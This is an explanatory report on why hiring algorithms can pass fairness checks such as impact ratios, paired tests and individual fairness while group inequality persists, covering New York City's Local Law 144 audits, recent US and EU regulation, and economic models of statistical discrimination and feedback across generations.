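# Why hiring algorithms can pass fairness checks while inequality persists, and what has been proposed instead

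## What a fairness check on a hiring system measures

Employers use hiring algorithms to find, rank and reject job applicants. Regulators, vendors and researchers check these programs for discrimination, for instance by comparing how they treat two similar applicants or the rates at which women and men get through a screening stage. A system can pass these fairness checks while inequality between groups persists for generations, because hiring itself helps to produce the qualifications, work records and training data that later checks take as given.

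### Where software acts in hiring

Employers usually advertise a job and gather candidates (sourcing), narrow the pool (screening), draw up a shortlist, hold interviews and make an offer. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) surveyed hiring software and found tools at almost every stage. Advertising systems choose who sees a vacancy, and search tools rank candidates for recruiters. Screening tools include questionnaires, chatbots, games that measure psychological traits, and models that score recorded video interviews. Near the end, some tools estimate whether a candidate will accept a given salary.

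Most of the filtering in hiring happens at the screening stage. A screening algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before a person decides. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes the standard version, résumé scoring. The developer gives a machine-learning program the résumés of current employees along with some measure of their performance, such as sales figures. The program finds the words that successful employees tended to use and scores new résumés on them. A person may still make the final choice, but from a list that the program has already shortened and ranked.

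The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, which gives employers a reason to automate. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. It also cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Among those whose firms had a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that qualified people are screened out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly.

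### Three checks

Individual fairness requires an employer to treat alike those applicants who are alike in the relevant respects. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d(x, y)$ is the distance between applicants $x$ and $y$ for the job, from 0 for interchangeable people to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. $M(x)$ is the set of chances the rule gives applicant $x$, and $D$ measures how far two such sets differ. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. So the chances of two applicants 0.1 apart may differ by at most ten percentage points.

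Dwork and colleagues wanted $d$, the distance between two applicants, to be a public measure that is open to debate and that a regulator or civil rights organisation might set. They conceded that getting such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme. In practice, people build $d$ from whatever information the application contains. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) does this for a small hiring dataset. It calculates the distance by dividing the gap between two applicants' job experience by the largest such gap in the data, then flags every pair whose outcomes differ by more than their distance.

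Statistical parity requires the employer to select each group at the same rate, without considering individuals. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Fabris and colleagues point out that subtracting the rates instead of dividing them hides large disparities when few applicants pass. If an employer shortlists 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is only one percentage point, but the women's impact ratio is 0.5.

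In 1978, the EEOC, the US federal agency for employment discrimination, and other agencies first issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, an impact ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Smaller gaps can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers. A working definition that combines the two tests treats adverse impact as a selection gap that is both large (a ratio below 0.8) and statistically significant.

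The EEOC's regulatory agenda of July 2026 planned to finalize the rescission of the guidelines in November, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). DLA Piper's *US federal* reports that the Justice Department has separately concluded that the guidelines on disparate-impact liability are unconstitutional. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute the guidelines interpret, remains in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over an unjustified gap in selection rates.

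The paired test checks for direct discrimination, meaning different treatment because of group membership itself. The tester sends two applications that differ only in the name or the stated group, and compares the answers. Fabris and colleagues review experiments of this kind in which employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. The test also works on software, and developers need it even when their program never reads a field marked "race" or "sex", since names and spoken languages can indicate either one.

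*Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* rightly notes that a paired test can count as a special case of individual fairness, in which two people who differ only in group are at distance zero. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) describes a related but more demanding criterion, counterfactual fairness, which requires the same prediction for a person and for that person's counterpart in another group. A causal model supplies the counterpart, so changing the group can also change the schooling or work history that followed from it, whereas a paired test leaves these unchanged.

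These checks all concern the fairness of the rule that turns an applicant's attributes into a decision, which is one meaning of procedural fairness. Psychologists use similar terms for how the process treats applicants, such as whether they get notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal.

### One pool, three hiring rules

Suppose eight people apply for a job, four from group A and four from group B, and the only relevant attribute is a test score out of 100. The distance between two people is the gap in their scores divided by 100. The employer can interview four people and considers three rules. The first is a weighted lottery in which each applicant's percentage chance of an interview is their score minus 15. The second invites everyone who scored 70 or more, and the third invites the two highest scorers from each group.

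| Applicant | Score | Weighted lottery | Cut-off at 70 | Top two per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 75% | yes | yes |
| A2 | 80 | 65% | yes | yes |
| A3 | 70 | 55% | yes | no |
| A4 | 60 | 45% | no | no |
| B1 | 80 | 65% | yes | yes |
| B2 | 60 | 45% | no | yes |
| B3 | 50 | 35% | no | no |
| B4 | 30 | 15% | no | no |
| Selection rate, A and B | | 60%, 40% | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% |
| Impact ratio of B | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
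| Individual fairness | | passes | fails near the cut-off | fails |
| Paired test | | passes | passes | fails |

The top-two rule has a perfect impact ratio but fails every other fairness check. A4 and B2 have the same score, but only B2 gets an interview. If A3 reapplied as a member of group B, the same application would rank second among the B's instead of third among the A's, and A3 would get an interview.

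The cut-off passes the paired test because it uses only the score. It also satisfies a loose reading of individual fairness, since candidates with equal scores get the same decision. It fails the strict condition because A3 and A4 are only 0.1 apart, yet one is certain to get an interview and the other is certain not to. Any hard line between close candidates has this problem, and Dwork and colleagues allow partly random decisions so that a rule can avoid it.

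The cut-off's impact ratio of 0.33 is low, but it proves very little because it comes from only eight people. If the employer assigned the four interviews at random, 34 of the 70 possible draws would produce a gap at least this wide in one direction or the other. With hundreds of applicants in each group, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The lottery satisfies individual fairness exactly but fails the four-fifths rule. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap their condition allows between two groups equals the average distance the members of one group must move to match the other, using the matching that requires the least total movement. Pairing the applicants from strongest to weakest gives gaps of 10, 20, 20 and 30 points, or 0.20 on average. A rule that meets the condition can therefore favour one group by up to 20 percentage points here, and the lottery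 reaches that limit. If the groups had the same scores, the limit would be zero. Individual fairness prevents a rule from magnifying an existing difference in scores, as the cut-off does by stretching it to 50 points, but it allows that difference to carry over into hiring.

A useless rule can also pass all three checks. For example, a rule that gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, regardless of score, would pass.

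Equal selection rates are easy to abuse. If the employer invites B3 and B4 in place of B1 and B2, the impact ratio stays at 1.00, but the B's who reach the interview are now the weakest in their group. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the poor results can then "justify" discrimination later. They mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in practice, in which audits ensure that firms interview enough minority candidates, but nobody takes as much care to ensure that firms invite the best ones. The same problem can arise unintentionally. Brookings describes a model that predicts performance perfectly for one group and no better than chance for another. Such a model can select both groups at the same rate while setting up many of its picks from the second group to fail.

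### What makes a check local

A local check tests a single decision, tool or stage at one point in time, and it takes the applicants and their attributes as given. Dwork and colleagues call their own work local, borrowing the term from a literature on distributive justice in which each policymaker looks after equal opportunity in one area, such as college admissions. They quote the economist H. Peyton Young's remark that no invisible hand adds such decisions up to a just society.

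The check leaves out people who never apply. Suppose B3 and B4 never see the advertisement. The cut-off at 70 now invites one B out of two, so the impact ratio doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, although the same four people get interviews. Fabris and colleagues cite several studies in which advertising platforms skewed the audience for job adverts by gender and race even though the advertisers had designed neutral campaigns. The EEOC's guidelines partly allow for this by letting regulators consider whether an employer discouraged a group from applying, and whether special recruiting made the pool unusual.

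The larger omission is why attributes differ between groups. Group A averages 75 on the test and group B averages 55, and none of the checks includes the reason for that gap.

A fairness check compares a model's current outputs across groups, so it also doesn't measure how past decisions shaped the model. Fabris and colleagues describe hiring as a loop in which decisions at each stage generate data for the other stages in the next round. For example, employers train some screening models to predict how long people will stay in a job, so managers' past dismissals can affect how those models assess new applicants.

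Even a check on a whole hiring process covers only one employer. US agencies normally start from the "bottom line", the combined effect of all the steps in filling a job, and don't act on individual steps if the total shows no adverse impact. The agencies' guidelines make an exception for a step that helps continue job patterns created by earlier discrimination, one of the few ways the test takes history into account. Brookings also warns that a tool with no disparate impact in a city may have one in a rural area.

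### Fair decisions and lasting gaps

Inequality between groups is self-perpetuating when its effects recreate it in the next round of hiring or the next generation. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen when employers ignore group membership and hire whoever has invested enough in skills. The rule is sensible because investment predicts who can do the job, and it treats equal investment equally. But people choose how much to invest, and investing is harder in a group with fewer resources. If hiring leaves that group's position weak, its next generation faces the same difficulty. Hu and Chen write that the cycle preserves "local procedural fairness" while "maintaining global disparate outcomes". Their model assumes that the groups have equal natural ability, so the gap in skills comes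 entirely from unequal circumstances.

A defender of individual fairness could reasonably reply that the distance $d$ can be revised. Dwork and colleagues suggest that where groups had unequal access to resources, one might treat the strongest members of one group as similar to the strongest members of the other. On that measure B2 is similar to A2, because each ranks second in their group, and the top-two rule begins to look fair. Hu and Chen answer that a better measure of similarity still misses the incentives. The hiring bar affects how much people invest before they apply, and comparing finished applications does not capture that effect.

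The three checks miss different problems. Hu and Chen's employers would pass the paired test and, in the loose sense, individual fairness. Their impact ratio could well fall below 0.8, but US law lets an employer defend such a gap by showing that the procedure predicts job performance, as it does here. The employer who invites the weakest members of group B easily passes the impact ratio check but clearly violates individual fairness. None of the three checks covers people who never saw the advertisement. An explanation of why inequality persists therefore has to identify, for each mechanism that keeps groups unequal, which check it escapes.

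## What required bias audits test and what they have reported

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers commission and publish fairness checks on commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The audit consists of calculating impact ratios, so the law's record shows how one kind of local check works in practice.

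### Which tools need an audit

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or a similar method to score, tag, rank or recommend candidates, but only if a computer picked at least some of the inputs or their weights. It doesn't cover a filter that a manager set to reject everyone without a degree.

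Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the output. The employer needs an audit if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's reading of the résumé does not need one. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that two employers can therefore use identical models and only one will need an audit.

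The rule covers early screening even when a person makes the final choice. But it defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover the advertising and search tools that affect who hears about a vacancy.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each federal race and ethnicity category, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor leaves applicants of unknown sex or race out of the calculation but has to report how many there are.

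Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor computes each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides one group's rate by another's as before. The result matches what happens to applicants only if the employer takes roughly the top half. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each score above the median, and nine of the ten highest scorers are men. The published impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top ten, the impact ratio for those interviews is 0.11.

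The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and still gives the category's size and rate. In the department's example, a résumé screener has assessed 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The only impact ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, with seven selected out of 17. They make up 0.7% of the sample, so the auditor could omit their ratio. Omitting it is statistically defensible, since one more selection would have raised it to 0.90, but the rule excludes the same small groups each time. Wright and colleagues found that the audits they collected left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

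No result counts as a failure under the law. The department's second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post those figures and keep using the tool, although someone might then sue under other discrimination laws.

### Whose data the audit uses

Auditors normally work from historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, which can be pooled from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data from another source, and the summary must explain how the auditor got it.

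Pooling can cancel out disparities that run in opposite directions. Suppose two employers use the same tool, with different cut-offs or for different jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 (men) |
| Employer Y | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 (women) |
| Pooled audit | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

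Both employers can post the last line. US guidelines, however, assess adverse impact job by job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that one vendor's pooled rates passed the four-fifths rule, while 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

### What the audit leaves out

The auditor examines the step that uses the tool. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, notes that the law doesn't require anyone to examine the rest of the hiring process. Her audit of Barcelona's public employment agency found overall parity between women and men but gaps by salary and age.

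The auditor also collects no data on qualifications, so the audit can't establish whether equally qualified people got similar scores or whether the scores predict job performance. In *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, a commentary for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), McCormack and Schwarz object that the audit doesn't test vendors' claims that their tools measure traits like "grit". The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

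The audits' most serious omission for the question of lasting inequality is change over time, because nobody has to compare one audit with the last. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The reports often lacked a version number for the tool. If an impact ratio changed, a reader couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the software, the applicants or the employer's cut-off.

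### How many employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues studied the law's first months by having 155 students act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly firms that had recruited from Cornell University, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool, and 11 had posted both.

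Nobody outside a company can tell whether it uses a tool that the law covers, so the study doesn't show that 5% of covered employers complied, although Galdón-Clavell describes the result that way. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

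The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. (The paper says 96% passed, but its count works out to 98%.) Selective publication probably explains part of the high pass rate. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who might sue, and a federal case can cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

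### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, who found that 2.3% of individual ratios fell below 0.8, because their reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. The comparison is rough because ratios within a report aren't independent.

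The low ratios are also hard to interpret. All of them came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected or scored at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern. Some of these gaps probably reflect discrimination or unequal backgrounds, and others are probably noise from small groups. The audits don't contain enough information to tell which are which.

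The ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison.

Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores come out roughly equal across large groups whatever the real tool does, so that audit did not measure bias in the tool. Other reports were difficult to attribute to a single employer because they used pooled data. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all describing tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses.

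Missing data is the largest problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants were selected and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

$$\frac{s}{n + x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

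In the city's résumé example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The demographic category of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 250 were selected.

Among the posted audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The assumption is extreme, since the applicants whose group is unknown surely don't all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues spread them across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

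McCormack and Schwarz describe an audit that calculated its race figures from 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million others because the applicant's race was unknown. People who state their race may differ from those who don't, and a bigger sample doesn't remove this possible bias.

### Enforcement

Enforcement of Local Law 144 depends on complaints. Job applicants have to notice that an employer used a covered tool without an audit, then report it to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

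DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including routing complaints properly, writing procedures, and having the tools demonstrated where appropriate.

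### What the audits are good for

The weaknesses of Local Law 144 come partly from its drafting, and the basic method has advantages. Calculating an impact ratio requires only counts of applicants and selections by group, so it is cheap and lets an employer test software whose workings it can't see. Wright and colleagues note that most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's code and training data.

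The results are also easy to check. Gerchick and colleagues redid the division and found audits in which the reported selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Outsiders could verify much less if audits used a more sophisticated measure of fairness, such as one that depends on a causal model.

Simple arithmetic can reveal a very large gap in selection rates. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, which involved a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. Their impact ratio would have been zero, so an audit like New York's would have exposed the gap if the law had covered age.

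Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may still do some good by forcing employers to pause, record outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. It's unclear whether that reduces discrimination, because nobody has to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public archive of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old ones. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their purpose, so that employers couldn't avoid the law by describing their procedures differently, and suggest that a stronger law could set a minimum impact ratio. These changes would make it possible to follow one tool's selection rates for years.

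### What other laws require

Federal pressure on employers to look for selection gaps has weakened. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, tells US agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its selection guidelines. Title VII still lets private plaintiffs sue, and it forbids employers from closing a gap by setting different test cut-offs for different groups. New York City's audits don't depend on the federal guidelines, because the city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rule.

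Some states have instead added rules on AI in employment decisions. California's regulations on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim. Amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

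The most important US lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023 against a company whose software screens applicants for other employers. On June 22, 2026, a federal judge allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the claims. On November 10, it asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

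The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing feedback between one round of hiring and the next. It classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that target job adverts, which New York's law leaves out. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. EU law has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, as Galdón-Clavell notes.

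Employers and vendors don't have to follow these high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring tools.

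Article 15's wording on feedback may also not cover a common case, in which a vendor sells a fixed model and replaces it each year with one trained on the employer's latest hires. Each model would stop learning once released, but the employer's past decisions would still shape its replacement. The Act's separate duty to examine training data for bias would cover some of this.

Both articles cover data that passes through the software. A provider could monitor its system for years, find it accurate and stable, and still miss the feedback in Hu and Chen's model, which occurs through people's investment in skills.

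## How a group-blind hiring rule can keep groups unequal

Decades before employers bought screening software, economists worked out how hiring can reproduce a skills gap between groups. They started from statistical discrimination, in which an employer can't tell how well an applicant would do the job and uses the applicant's group as a clue. An employer can do this purely for profit, without disliking the group. Group-blind hiring removes the clue, but whether it also closes the gap depends on why the groups' skills differ.

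### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to two papers that economists often cite together but that explain inequality differently. In Edmund Phelps's model of 1972, the groups differ from the start, for reasons outside the model. An employer sees a test score $\theta$, which equals the applicant's skill $q$ plus random error, and estimates the skill by averaging the score with the mean $\mu$ of the applicant's group:

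$$E(q \mid \theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\theta + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\mu$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much skill varies within the group, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ measures how much error the test contains. If the two are equal, the score and the group mean get equal weight. An applicant who scores 80 then has an estimated skill of 75 if their group averages 70, but 65 if it averages 50. An employer who ignored group membership would treat these two applicants alike, but the 20-point gap between the group averages would remain, because nothing in the model changes it.

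Phelps also considered two groups with the same average skill and a noisier test for one of them. Lundberg and Startz showed in 1983 that if people can choose how much to train, members of the group with the noisier test train less, because employers give their scores less weight and extra training earns them less. A screening model that predicts poorly for one group could have the same effect.

Kenneth Arrow's model of 1973 starts with identical groups, and the difference between them comes from employers' beliefs. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned this into a model of promotion to a better job. Both groups face the same range of training costs and the same pay for the same work. The employer sees a worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker has trained. If the employer believes that a share $\pi$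 of a group has trained, it sets a test standard $s^*(\pi)$ for that group, and a higher $\pi$ means an easier standard. Workers train if the cost is no more than the benefit $\beta(s)$, which is the value of the better job times the extra chance of getting it that training brings. A belief confirms itself when the share who then train is exactly $\pi$:

$$\pi = G\big(\beta(s^*(\pi))\big)$$

$G(c)$ is the share of workers who can train at a cost of $c$ or less. The equation can have several solutions, and two identical groups can end up at different solutions.

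Suppose, for example, that the better job is worth 1 to every worker and that workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The test gives a clear pass to 40% of trained workers and a clear fail to 80% of untrained workers, and all other results are unclear. The employer loses three times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one. It therefore promotes someone with an unclear result only if that person is at least 75% likely to have trained.

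| | Employers believe 80% have trained | Employers believe 40% have trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Decision on unclear results | promote | reject |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Share of workers for whom training pays | 80% | 40% |

Employers' beliefs are accurate in both columns, so if they hold the first belief about one group and the second about another, their own records will support both. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes this as a failure of coordination, because employers and the disadvantaged group's workers would do better if they could move together to the higher level. No single employer can bring that about. As Coate and Loury explain, workers train before they know which employer they will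 meet, so one firm's easier standard barely affects their decision to train.

Group-blind promotion would remove the inequality in this model. If employers had to treat equal test results equally, both groups would have the same reason to train and would train at the same rate. With groups of equal size, employers in the example would start by believing that 60% of all workers had trained, promote everyone with an unclear result, and soon find that 80% of both groups had trained. But if the disadvantaged group made up more than three quarters of the workforce, that initial belief would be below 50%, employers would reject everyone with an unclear result, and both groups would settle at 40%.

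Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator would need to see everything the employer relied on. Software weakens their objection, since a scoring program can record its inputs and apply one standard to everybody. That makes it more important to know whether a single standard would be enough to end the inequality.

### When the cost of skills depends on the group

Coate and Loury's result relies on training requiring the same money and effort from both groups. Hu and Chen drop that assumption. Their two groups, B and W, have the same distribution of ability, but a group's past success at work affects how much money or effort its younger members need to get the same education.

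Hu and Chen measure a group's past success by its reputation, the share of all its members who have recently produced good results in skilled jobs. A group-blind employer never looks at reputation, but it affects the resources people have before they apply. Of two equally able people, the one whose group has the lower reputation finds it harder to become qualified. Hu and Chen distinguish ability, which people have before they make any choices, from qualification, which they earn by investing.

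The employer sees only how much each applicant has invested. Because investment predicts who can do the job, its best strategy is to hire everyone whose investment is above a single threshold. If group B starts with a lower reputation than group W, reaching that threshold costs its members more. Only the most able members of B find it worthwhile, while less able members of W still reach it, so fewer people from B get skilled jobs. In the model, anyone who misses the first skilled job can never compete for a later one.

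Workers hired from B are at least as likely to be qualified as those hired from W, and on average they have more ability, so their performance gives the employer no reason to lower its hiring standard. But the group's reputation depends on all its members, including those who never got a skilled job, so it stays low, and the next cohort of B faces the same high costs.

Hu and Chen prove that the gap in performance among people in skilled jobs shrinks from one round to the next. The gap in reputation can be larger, because W has more of its members in those jobs, and they find that this gap "is not guaranteed to contract". The labour market "may thus reach" a steady state in which the groups remain unequal. Hu and Chen (2017) similarly write in *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market*, an earlier version of the work, that such outcomes "may be immovable without targeted intervention".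 Neither paper shows that the gap must last under group-blind hiring, or calculates how strong the feedback would have to be to make it last.

### How strong the feedback has to be

The following illustration is original and much simpler than Hu and Chen's model. Two groups of equal size have ability spread evenly from 0 to 1. A worker clears the employers' bar if their ability is at least

$$t\,(1 - b\,h)$$

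where $h$ is the share of the worker's group that got jobs in the last generation. The number $b$ is the strength of the feedback. If $b$ is 0, the last generation's jobs make no difference, and a larger $b$ means that a well-employed group's children need less ability to reach the bar. Employers choose $t$, the difficulty of the bar, so that 40% of all workers clear it. They use the same $t$ for both groups.

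Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B got jobs in the last generation. If $b = 1$, employers have to set $t = 1$. Workers in A then need an ability of at least 0.4 and workers in B need at least 0.8, so 60% of A and 20% of B get jobs again. The same happens in every later generation. Other values of $b$ give different results.

| Generation | $b = 0.8$: A, B | $b = 1$: A, B | $b = 1.1$: A, B |
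|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0%, 20.0% | 60.0%, 20.0% | 60.0%, 20.0% |
| 1 | 54.1%, 25.9% | 60.0%, 20.0% | 63.6%, 16.4% |
| 2 | 50.0%, 30.0% | 60.0%, 20.0% | 67.8%, 12.2% |
| 3 | 47.0%, 33.0% | 60.0%, 20.0% | 72.7%, 7.3% |
| 4 | 45.0%, 35.0% | 60.0%, 20.0% | 78.6%, 1.4% |
| 5 | 43.5%, 36.5% | 60.0%, 20.0% | 80.0%, 0.0% |

Each generation's gap is the previous gap multiplied by $tb$, or $0.6b/(1-0.4b)$, until one group has no jobs. When $b = 0.8$, the gap shrinks by about 29% a generation, from 40 points to about 7 after five generations. When $b = 1.1$, the gap grows by about 18% a generation, even if it starts at a single point.

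Whether the gap persists therefore depends on the strength of the feedback, which can't be determined from the hiring rule alone because the rule is the same in all three columns. Even where the gap closes, it closes slowly. If a generation is 25 years, B's impact ratio takes 125 years to rise above 0.8 when $b = 0.8$.

### Which checks notice

In the steady state, 60% of A and 20% of B clear the bar. Like any single cut-off, this bar passes the paired test and the loose version of individual fairness.

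Whether a hiring rule passes the four-fifths test depends on who applies. If everyone does, the impact ratio is 20/60, or 0.33, and the hiring rule fails. But people who know they fall below the bar have little reason to apply. If only those above it apply, both groups have a selection rate of 100%, and the impact ratio is 1.00. The employers' decisions and the groups' prospects are the same in both cases.

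Passing the check this way takes a lot of self-selection. The ratio reaches 0.8 only if fewer than about 8% of people below the bar apply, assuming that proportion is the same in each group. Real applicants don't know the bar that exactly, so a gap this wide would usually show up to some extent. A smaller gap could disappear more easily, and so could this one if discouragement were stronger in group B.

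A counterfactual fairness check would catch the problem regardless of who applied. A worker from B with an ability of 0.6 falls below the bar but would have cleared it after growing up in A, where skills are easier to acquire. An auditor would need a causal model of how people in each group acquire skills, and no employer's records contain one. A simpler method is to compare the share of each group, including people who didn't apply, that holds skilled jobs in successive cohorts. This would measure the gap and its direction but not its cause, and it suits a statistics agency better than an employer.

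### Evidence on the feedback

Hu and Chen take the link between a group's standing and its members' costs from earlier research and don't estimate its size. *Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024) supports a link of this kind with data on 57 million children in the United States. It divides the children into communities by race, parental income and county, and finds that where the employment rate of parents rose, children did better as adults. The effect was larger for children who moved to such a community at a younger age, which suggests that the surroundings mattered and not only the kind of family that lived there.

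In a chart from the same project, *Social Interaction Matters* (2024), children's later incomes followed employment among the parents of children in their own school grade much more closely than employment among the parents of children in the grades above and below. Facebook friendships show the same pattern. Chetty and colleagues conclude that the effect works through social interaction and that changes in one generation can pass to the next.

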